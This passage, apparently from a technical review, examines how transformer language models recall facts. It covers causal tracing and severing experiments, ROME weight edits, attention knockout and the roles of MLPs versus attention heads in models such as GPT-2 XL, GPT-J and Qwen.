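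The choice between probabilities and logits also affects the shape of the curves. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Meng and colleagues measured probabilities. If the right answer starts at 1% and each of three MLPs adds 1.5 to its logit, with the other logits unchanged, its probability rises to 4.3%, then 16.9%, then 47.6%. The last MLP appears to contribute about two thirds of the recovery, although all three raised the logit by the same amount.

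Measuring effects in probabilities can even create an interaction that is absent from the logits. Suppose the right answer again starts at 1%, and that the clean state and the MLPs' response each add 2 to its logit, independently of each other. Either one alone raises the probability to 6.9%, but together they raise it to 35.5%. The MLP gap is then 28.6 points, while the MLP-only effect is 5.9 points. The 22.7-point difference comes entirely from the conversion to probabilities.

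Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. But the corrupted model probably favours a wrong answer, so an intervention that merely disrupts the model can lower that answer's logit and improve the difference without recovering the fact. A severed run mixes clean and corrupted values in a way the model would never produce by itself, so checking the right answer's own logit is also worthwhile.

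## The view that MLPs at the subject recall the fact

Meng and colleagues drew their account of how GPT-2 XL recalls a fact from the severing results on that model. In this account, each middle-layer MLP at the last subject token takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject that the model memorised during training. These outputs accumulate in the token's hidden state. Attention in the high layers then copies the sum to the last prompt token, where the model makes its prediction.

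They call this the localised factual association hypothesis. It places a fact in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They also conjecture that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well.

For the Space Needle prompt, the MLPs at "le" would add a representation of Seattle, and attention at "downtown" would copy it to that position. Causal masking hides the words "is in downtown" from these MLPs, so they can't look up only the property needed to complete the prompt. If the hypothesis is right, they must add several properties, perhaps including the tower's city, architect and age, and later layers must select the relevant one.

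### How an MLP could store a fact

The hypothesis builds on Geva and colleagues' 2021 proposal that an MLP works as a key-value memory. The MLP's first matrix and nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a pattern of neuron activations, which is the key. Its second matrix turns the key into the value, the vector that the MLP adds to the hidden state.

Meng and colleagues applied this idea to the second matrix as a whole rather than to single neurons. One matrix can hold many pairs of keys and values. If the keys $k_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, we can store all their values $v_i$ in

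$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by $k_j$ then gives exactly $v_j$, because $k_i^\top k_j$ is zero for every other key $k_i$. Real keys overlap, so retrieval is approximate, and facts about subjects with similar keys can interfere.

In these terms, the key for the Space Needle is the pattern of activations that its name produces in the MLP at "le", and the value is a vector that carries what the model has learned about the Space Needle. The severing experiment can show that the model needs the MLPs' response to the name, but not that this response works as a key and a value.

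### The second severing experiment, on GPT-J

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the severing experiment on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). They used 501 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and the same noise settings as before.

In GPT-J, unlike in GPT-2 XL, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so whatever attention brings to "le" in one layer first reaches an MLP in the next.

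Severing the MLPs opened a large gap between the curves, and the gap shrank after layer 8. Severing attention did not shift the curve. This claim is stronger than the one about GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues reported only that severing attention produced no similar gap.

The attention result mattered more for GPT-J because an earlier measurement had pointed the other way. When they restored ten-layer windows of attention outputs at the last subject token, the earliest layers had a strong effect, which GPT-2 XL had not shown. The first paper had already noticed the difference in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, and had offered two explanations:

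- Attention's weights might play a larger part in storing facts in these models.
- Having fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, these models might have to gather the subject's name in just one or two of them, which would concentrate attention's effect.

The second explanation fits GPT-J, which has 28 layers, better than GPT-NeoX, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. But Meng and colleagues favoured it after the severing experiment. They concluded that early attention in GPT-J probably recognises the tokens of a name as one unit, and that it is not an important mediator of recall. The flat attention curve is weaker evidence for this if the restored states already contained what early attention gathers.

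### Choosing layers from the gap

Meng and colleagues used the GPT-J curves to decide which MLPs to edit. They chose layers 3 to 8, where they said the gap was largest.

But as the example with three MLPs showed, the MLPs that contribute are roughly those across which the gap closes, not those where it is largest. If the gap fell steadily from layer 3 and was small by layer 8, the chosen range would be right. If it stayed flat until layer 8 and then fell, the contributing MLPs would be above that range. The description that the gap "diminishes after layer 8" is consistent with both cases.

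Their editing tests give some separate support for the choice. They compared edits to five sets of MLP layers, four within the region where MLPs had a high causal effect and one in the late layers, where the effect was low. Editing the late layers worked considerably worse. Among the sets in the high-effect region, editing more layers gave better results, as we might expect if several MLPs each contribute to recalling the fact.

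### Writing a new fact into an MLP

Severing changes a model's activations for a single run. To test whether the weights hold facts, Meng and colleagues changed the weights with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). If a small change to one MLP could give the model a new fact that it then used in other contexts, this would suggest such an MLP can store facts.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key $k_*$ that the name produces at its last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP put it out at that token. Finally, it changes the MLP's second matrix so that the old key retrieves the new value:

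$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as required. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the MLP receives across a large sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other stored pairs.

For GPT-2 XL, they edited layer 18, which they describe as the centre of the MLPs' causal effect. They had also placed the switch from keys to values there, based on the severed curves. On that reading, an edit at a much lower layer would still rely on later MLPs to process the inserted value.

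They also tried edits at other layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to other wordings, with a peak at layer 18. This agrees with the causal traces, at least on average.

The table compares ROME at layer 18 with constrained fine-tuning, which trains an MLP on the new sentence by gradient descent but limits how much each weight can change. Meng and colleagues tested both on 7,500 false facts. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the new object became more probable than the true one. The third gives the share in which the true object remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect, such as other buildings in the same city.

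| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME, layer 18 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning of an MLP, layer 0 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

ROME's results on paraphrases and similar subjects show that the edit carried over to other wordings of the fact without simply making "Paris" more likely everywhere. Meng and colleagues later inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once by spreading the edits over layers 3 to 8. The new object was then more probable than the original one on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the paraphrases, so these layers can hold many new associations.

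### Editing attention instead

According to the hypothesis, late attention reads out what the MLPs have recalled. Meng and colleagues tested this by editing attention in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of attention's causal effect at the last prompt token. They fine-tuned the matrices that determine which tokens attention draws on and what information it copies from them, again limiting how much each weight could change.

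Meng and colleagues used ROME, which edits an MLP, and a separate edit to attention to teach the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Both edited models completed the sentence used for the edit with "Rome". When the prompt was "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with the edited MLP called it the symbol of Rome, while the model with the edited attention called it a symbol of France. When prompted for what stands across from the tower, the first model named St. Peter's Basilica and the second named the Eiffel Tower itself. Meng and colleagues took this to mean that the MLP edit had changed the recalled fact, while the attention edit had changed only the choice of words after a particular prompt.

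The edits being compared differ in method as well as location, and the table above shows why this matters. Constrained fine-tuning of an MLP also taught GPT-2 XL the edited sentence almost every time, but the edit carried over to only about half of the paraphrases. Constrained fine-tuning can therefore produce this kind of failure even in an MLP. That edit was in a different layer and had a different limit on the weights, so we can't use it to judge how well the attention edit should have done.

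Layer 33 is also the wrong place to test whether attention at the subject stores anything. The GPT-J paper comes closer to testing this, since Meng and colleagues edited both early and late attention there and found both considerably worse than editing MLPs. But they derived their update by treating an MLP's second matrix as a key-value memory, which may have put attention at a disadvantage. Comparing late MLPs with earlier ones is cleaner because the type of module stays the same.

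### From needed to stored

The MLPs at "le" could be necessary in at least two ways. They might supply "Seattle", as they would under the hypothesis. Or they might only turn "Space", "Need" and "le" into a clear representation of the Space Needle, which weights elsewhere in the model use to derive the city. Freezing the MLPs would remove the recovery in both cases, so the severing gap can't be used to tell them apart.

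The editing results were meant to fill this gap in the argument. They show that an MLP's weights can store a new association between a subject and an object, and that the rest of the model can use it. But the hypothesis also requires that the model's original facts are stored in those weights.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that trace strongly to that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and measured the share of the lost probability that each window recovered. They then edited the same fact with ROME at several layers, one at a time, and measured how far the new answer's probability rose, as a share of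 the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, the default layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers could still change those facts.

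Part of the explanation could be that the edits nearly always succeeded. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and the tracing effect still added just 2.4 percentage points.

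They checked several other possible explanations:

- Measuring the tracing effect only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edits, led to the same conclusion.
- So did restricting the analysis to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Facts spread thinly over the whole network were therefore not the cause.
- Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely resembles causal tracing itself. Even then, it explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

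Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. ROME's procedure makes this plausible, because it searches for whatever output at the chosen layer will produce the new answer. This search can succeed even if that layer didn't store the old answer, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

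The best layer also depends on the editing method. When Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for ordinary fine-tuning of MLP weights, they chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. If edit success revealed where facts are stored, they would be near the bottom of GPT-2 XL and towards the top of GPT-J.

Supporters of the hypothesis can point to the conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, edits should succeed even in layers where tracing shows little effect. But ROME worked in GPT-J from layer 1 to layer 25, well beyond the middle. Hase and colleagues find it surprising that so many layers could store a fact, since swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage to a transformer. They cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues for this, but Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as finding that changing the order of layers makes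 little difference. Both descriptions could be right if the model tolerates small changes in order but not large ones.

The study does not challenge the severing result. Hase and colleagues restored windows of MLP outputs without severing anything, and they edited only MLPs, so they did not compare MLPs with attention. They also say that causal tracing has helped to reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token. Their result weakens the case for using editing to confirm that a particular layer stores a particular fact. We could test the severing experiment more directly by measuring the MLP gap for each fact and checking whether the layers where it closes predict where edits work best.

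### Grammar is localised too

Another objection is that information other than facts also seems to be localised in MLPs. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "those horses" and "that horses". Most of their detailed results are for BERT, which fills in missing words. They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron influenced a prediction, then looked for neurons that scored highly across many sentences.

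The same neuron stood out for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and another stood out for most pairings with "this" or "that". By the study's measures, agreement between these words and their nouns was about as concentrated as factual relations, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "two" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely.

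The neuron did not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Switching it off also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical, because the word is more common with plural nouns. Switching off the identified neurons had clear effects on probability, but it changed the model's choice between the singular and plural forms in at most 5.2% of cases.

Grammatical number is also concentrated in a few MLP neurons, so we shouldn't treat such concentration as a sign of factual memory in particular. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns in how words go together, which may be interpretable but don't amount to knowledge. The finding about grammatical number doesn't refute the hypothesis that MLPs store facts, because that hypothesis allows them to store other things as well.

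Their method also differs from severing. A high gradient score for a neuron in BERT's upper layers doesn't imply that freezing the earlier MLPs of a GPT model would disrupt agreement. They also ran ordinary causal traces on agreement in GPT-2 XL and could no longer distinguish an early site from a late one. They report that many factual traces lack the distinction too, so the agreement result alone doesn't show that the early site is specific to looking up facts about a name. Running the severing experiment on agreement would be a useful control, because if freezing the MLPs produced the same gap there, the gap would be a poor sign of factual recall.

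Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits behave like knowledge. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The edits succeeded on more than 96% of the original prompts, but far less often when a prompt reversed the relation or used a synonym.

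The hypothesis is compatible with much of this. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the associations run in one direction, so a sentence about the Space Needle and one about Seattle's landmark need separate edits. A memory that uses the subject as its key should behave this way. "Ottawa" produces a different key from "Canada", as "tooth pain" does from "toothache", and an edit to one key need not affect another.

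But this reply also narrows the hypothesis. Hase and colleagues note that the paraphrases in these editing tests always keep the exact wording of the subject. ROME's 96.4% therefore shows that an edit survives changes to the rest of the sentence, but not that it is tied to the thing the subject names. The MLP may store something closer to an association with a particular string of tokens than to a fact about the thing they name.

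### The first MLP as an extended embedding

An MLP could also be necessary without storing facts. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears, and the first MLP may act as an extension of that embedding, converting it into a form that later modules can use. Freezing that MLP at its damaged output would then harm almost any task, including tasks that don't involve facts, and produce a gap at the lowest layers.

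GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so its first MLP receives only the token's embedding. Its output for a given token is therefore the same in every prompt, and we could replace it with a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It can't store where the Space Needle is, because it has no access to the rest of the name when it processes "le". In GPT-2 XL, the first MLP also receives the first layer's attention output, so its output can depend on earlier tokens.

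However, the first MLP can account for very little of the measured gap. The earliest point on the curves comes from restoring the hidden state after the first layer, which already includes the first MLP's clean output, so freezing that MLP changes nothing. Freezing it could produce a gap only if the experimenter restored the embedding instead.

The gap extends to layer 8 of GPT-J and to around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, so this objection can explain it only if it applies to a whole series of MLPs. These MLPs might gradually combine the tokens of a name into a representation of the thing it refers to. This possibility is more serious, because the model would then need these MLPs to recognise the Space Needle but would store its location elsewhere.

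To separate recognition from recall, we could examine the hidden states at "le" while the MLPs are frozen. We could train one simple classifier on clean hidden states to identify the landmark and another to identify its city, then apply both to the severed run. If the landmark was still readable but the city wasn't, the MLPs probably add the fact in a normal run. If neither was readable, the MLPs might be needed just to recognise the name. The classifiers would need testing on landmarks outside their training data, because the city classifier could otherwise learn for itself which landmark belongs to which city.

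## The view that attention heads extract the answer at the end of the prompt

Even if the MLPs at "le" recall the fact, attention still has to carry the result to "downtown". Meng and colleagues measured this step by restoring ten neighbouring attention outputs at the last prompt token. Restoring the window centred on layer 32 raised the average probability of the right answer from 8.47% to 16.5%. This indirect effect of about 8.0 points is 43% of the total effect, and is larger than the effect of restoring the best window of MLP outputs at the last subject token.

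The clean attention outputs might carry "Seattle" because the MLPs at "le" had already produced it, or because attention turned a representation of the tower into the name of its city. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives attention this larger role. In its account, early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the representation at the last subject token. Information about the relation then moves to the last prompt token, where attention extracts the requested attribute from the subject.

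### Blocking links to the last token

Geva and colleagues used CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They left the prompts intact and blocked attention between chosen tokens, a method they call attention knockout. To stop "downtown" from attending to "le" in a given layer, they set the attention score for that pair to minus infinity in every head, as causal masking does for later tokens. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, then measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

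Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60% in both models. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

The 60% figure is probably too high as a measure of what the subject contributes. Blocking attention to a prompt's first token hurts the prediction a lot whatever that token is, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. Blocking could also understate the subject's contribution, because "is" or "in" may have picked up information from "le" in earlier layers, and "downtown" can still read it from them.

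They also blocked attention from the last prompt token to all but one of the subject tokens in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived if the last token could still attend to the end of the name, but typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability if it could attend only to an earlier part. This fits the early site found by causal tracing, though this experiment adds no noise.

Later work has found this late transfer from the subject in other languages and in models other than GPT. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout on English and non-English prompts and found that blocking the subject and relation in layers 10 to 20 caused large drops for both. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the knockout to Mamba models, which pass information along the text in a running state instead of using ordinary attention heads. Cutting the flow from the subject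 to the last token in the later middle layers again lowered the answer's probability. These knockouts show when information moves, but not whether it is the answer or just the subject's identity.

### What the last subject token contains

To find out what information attention heads could extract, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final prediction step to hidden states in the middle of the network. This ranks the whole vocabulary for each state. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

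They then collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in them, leaving out common words. They call this share the attributes rate. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the other positions they tested. The average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of these associations must come from the layers.

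The attributes rate is a loose measure. A word can appear in a paragraph about someone without being a fact about them. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the tokens are true attributes, or that the requested attribute is among them.

Geva and colleagues next zeroed the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The severing experiment gave a similar result, although it used a corrupted prompt, fixed the outputs at their values from the corrupted run instead of at zero, and measured the answer's probability instead of the content of the hidden state. The agreement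 is decent evidence that MLPs do most of the enrichment.

A particular fact may not need every MLP in a ten-layer window. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can produce a given attribute. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these sets often skipped layers. If layers are redundant, the effect of knocking out one window may also understate what that window normally does.

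### Reading out one attribute

If attention at the last prompt token extracts the answer, its output there should rank the answer highly when projected onto the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues projected each layer's attention output at this token and counted an extraction event whenever the top-ranked token was the model's eventual answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

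| Module output at the last prompt token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, links to the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, links to the other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLPs | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention and MLP modules can both produce an event on the same prompt, so their figures for GPT-2 XL aren't shares of a whole, even though they add up to almost 100%. Attention produces events more often. Yet with the subject blocked, attention still put the right answer first on 30.2% of the prompts. Some of these answers may be good guesses from the relation alone, and for others, information about the subject may have travelled through later tokens.

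Extraction also depends on the enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's hidden states from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other tokens' states had a weaker effect.

The structure of a head limits what "extracting the requested attribute" can mean. Leaving out normalisation, the output of one head at the last token $T$ is

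$$\sum_k \alpha_{Tk}\, W_{VO}\, h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the hidden state of token $k$ in the layer below, $\alpha_{Tk}$ is the attention weight that the head gives to it, and $W_{VO}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies out. Since the state at "le" can't depend on the relation, neither can $W_{VO}h_k$ for that token, and the relation can change only the weight in front of it. So one head can't pull out the city on one prompt and the architect on another. The model needs different heads for different kinds of attributes, and the relation can select among them only by changing how strongly they attend to "le".

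### Heads whose outputs add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that this selection is far from strict. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts covering ten relations, counting a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's ten highest logits. Because a head's output is a sum over tokens, they could split its direct effect on each logit into a part read from the subject and a part read from the relation. (*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar split to measure what each head takes from the last token of the subject.)

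They sorted the heads by the ratio of these two parts, for each relation separately:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect on the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. They often extract attributes that nobody asked for. One such head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. On a prompt that asks for a country, they promote many countries, whoever or whatever the subject is.
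- Mixed heads read substantial amounts from both.

MLPs at the last token also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one. The correct answer wins because it is promoted both for its link to the subject and for being the right type. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Seattle", "tower" and "Washington", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Seattle", "Chicago" and "Paris". If all the logits started out equal, either group alone would leave "Seattle" tied with two other words. Together they put it 2 ahead of the other four, which makes it about seven times as probable as each of them.

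Causal tracing mostly misses relation heads because they do much the same thing in the clean and corrupted runs. The late-site result of 8.0 points therefore mainly reflects heads whose outputs depend on the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but they checked only two relations in those models. They describe the boundary of the mixed group as fuzzy and don't measure how much each mechanism matters. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

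Mixed heads often raise the score of the right answer even through the part of their output that comes from the relation tokens, because information about the subject has already spread to those tokens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a related result for single-token subjects: in every model tested, causal tracing gave a larger effect at the relation token right after the subject. Attention can therefore sometimes read the fact from tokens other than the last subject token. The paper also reports that attention plays a larger role in Qwen models than in the GPT family.

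### Tracing one fact through a circuit

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the smallest network of heads and MLPs that can produce a fact. They zeroed the connections between modules one at a time and kept only those whose removal lowered the right answer's probability by more than a threshold. In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept over 70% of the model's performance on average, but this varied widely by type of fact. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the share of held-out questions with the right answer in the top ten fell from 93% in the full model to 13% in the circuit.

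For the prompt "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 attends to "France", and another in the same layer attends to the relation and promotes words such as "language". Both heads feed the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" is the top-ranked token at the end of the prompt.

Earlier researchers had described heads like the first one as moving the subject to the last token, where an MLP converts it into the answer. That would mean recall happens in the MLPs at the end of the prompt. But Yao and colleagues found that the head's output already contained "French", while the probability of "France" at the last token stayed near zero. On this prompt, the head seems to extract an attribute, as in Geva and colleagues' account, and the MLP makes it the top prediction.

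Yao and colleagues disagree with Geva and colleagues about timing. They saw the answer's rank improve gradually through the early and middle layers instead of in a late extraction step. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-2 Medium has only 24 layers, so its layer 14 is proportionally about as deep as layer 29 or 30 of GPT-2 XL.

### Why severing at the subject doesn't test extraction

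Extraction happens in the attention modules at the final token, "downtown", and these still run when the experimenter severs the MLPs or attention at the last subject token, "le". The lack of a clear gap from severing attention at "le" is therefore not evidence against extraction by attention at "downtown". If MLPs enrich the subject representation and later attention layers extract the answer from it, we should expect a large gap from severing MLPs at "le" and little or no gap from severing attention there, which is what Meng and colleagues found.

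Severing all the attention at "downtown" wouldn't settle the matter either, because nothing from the restored state at "le" could then reach the answer. The indirect effect would be zero at every layer, wherever the fact is stored. Severing a few heads or a limited range of layers would be more informative.

The MLP-severed curve is evidence against one extreme version of the attention view, in which the late heads can produce "Seattle" from the barely processed state at "le". If they could, restoring a clean state in the lowest layers should recover the answer even with the MLPs frozen. It mostly doesn't, at least while the rest of the name stays corrupted.

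### Do the heads copy the attribute or supply it?

Meng and colleagues hypothesize that late attention only copies information, but Geva and colleagues argue that the heads' weights often also encode the link from subject to attribute.

Their evidence comes from applying a head's matrix $W_{VO}$ directly to token embeddings, without running the model on a prompt. For each extraction event, they checked whether the right attribute was among the ten tokens that a head most strongly associates with any token of the subject's name. They found such a head for 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", and another links "Chicago" to "Illinois".

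This check only approximates what attention heads do, because they operate on hidden states that many layers have already changed. It also leaves most extraction events unexplained. Some of the links connect a fragment of a name to an attribute, such as "Hiro" to "Japanese" or "oglu" to "Turkish". These would help a model guess someone's nationality from their name, but they are not facts about a particular person.

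Geva and colleagues also argue that attention does more than pass on an answer that already ranks first in the subject's hidden state. At extraction events, the attribute ranked first in the attention output but 999.5th on average in the subject's hidden state. But in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that average is still within the top 2%. The subject's state may also encode the attribute in a form that the final prediction step can't decode directly, in which case the head would only be converting it into one that it can.

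The best evidence for copying comes from edits to MLPs. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" in the subject and promoted "controller". After they used ROME to change the answer to "Intel", the same head promoted "Intel", although the edit had not changed the head's weights. So heads can pass on an association that an MLP has supplied. But ROME selects an MLP output that the existing heads can use, so the example doesn't establish that heads merely copy when the model recalls facts it learned in training.

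In principle, a transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if either module has enough parameters. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Storing more in attention's value matrices reduces how much the MLP must store, and vice versa.

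The MLPs at the last token might also supply part of the association. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several right answers, describes a way to examine this by blocking attention from the last token to the subject and comparing the MLP outputs at the last token before and after. A change would mean these MLPs use information about the subject, though they could be boosting an answer that attention had already extracted.

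The distinction between a head copying the answer and supplying it is also not sharp. A head applies a fixed linear map to the state at "le", so if it writes "Seattle" from that state, a linear classifier could read "Seattle" there too. It is more useful to ask how general the map is. An experimenter could alter a head's matrix just enough to stop it producing "Seattle" for the Space Needle, then test other Seattle landmarks. If the head also stopped producing "Seattle" for them, it was probably translating a shared representation of Seattle that the MLPs had supplied. If only the Space Needle was affected, the link between it and Seattle would more likely be stored in the head's own weights.

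## The view that early attention at the subject also carries the fact

The attention modules at "le" have to bring in the rest of the name, but they might also add facts about the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues considered this possibility when they found strong early attention effects in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. After severing attention in GPT-J, they favoured the explanation that early attention only gathers the name.

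The MLP effects at the last subject token were still large in both models, and in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. So the traces hinted only that attention might store facts alongside the MLPs.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 models and makes a stronger claim, that in the Qwen models, early attention at the last subject token contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do.

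### Restoring, severing and zeroing

The 17 models come from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families. The ones named DeepSeek are Qwen or LLaMA models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, Choe and colleagues sampled 100 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly, then ran three tests at the last subject token.

The first experiments used ordinary causal tracing, adding noise to the subject and then restoring attention or MLP outputs. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the large effects came from early MLPs. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, early attention also had large effects.

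Next they severed each module type. Severing the early MLPs greatly reduced the recovery in all four models, but severing early attention in the two Qwen-based models hardly changed it. To check whether they had frozen the right layers, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unevenly a module type's effect is spread over the layers:

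$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |E_i - E_j|}{2L \sum_i E_i}$$

$E_i$ is the effect at layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 0 if every layer has the same effect. If one layer has the whole effect, the coefficient is 0.75 with four layers and closer to 1 with more. In the two Qwen-based models, most of attention's effect was in the fourth layer, while in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B it was spread more evenly.

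They then severed the layers where each module type's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the average indirect effect this removed.

| Model | MLPs severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

Severing attention reduces the effect least in the two models with the strongest early attention effects, and in the DeepSeek model it raises the effect very slightly. The restoration results would suggest the opposite order.

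The figure for GPT-2 XL is also surprising because Meng and colleagues saw no gap for attention in this model similar to the one for MLPs, yet here severing only selected attention layers removed almost a third of the effect. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different facts and froze different sets of layers. But it suggests that attention at the last subject token may matter more in GPT-2 XL than the original description implies.

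Choe and colleagues concluded that severing had failed to suppress attention's influence because information could take other routes. They therefore adapted the knockout that Geva and colleagues had used to study what the last subject token contains. They zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at that token in five consecutive layers at a time and collected the model's 50 highest-ranked output tokens.

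They scored these tokens with a looser version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate. A token counted if a sentence-similarity model gave it a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any word kept from the Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, even if the token itself didn't appear there. They wanted to credit synonyms, which exact matching misses, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. At 0.7, "computer" matches "laptop" (0.71), but "movie" doesn't match "cinema" (0.68).

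Zeroing the early MLPs substantially lowered the score in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention also lowered it substantially. Restoration and zeroing therefore both point to early attention in the Qwen-based models, but severing does not.

Like the attributes rate, the score doesn't measure whether the model still gives the requested answer. The score could fall because the model has lost a stored fact or because it no longer recognises the subject.

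### Exceptions and the question of depth

The pattern is less consistent across all 17 models. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, but zeroing early attention clearly lowered the score. Restoration and zeroing can therefore give different results from each other, as well as from severing. GPT-2 Large, unlike most of the GPT family, had a sizeable early attention effect under restoration.

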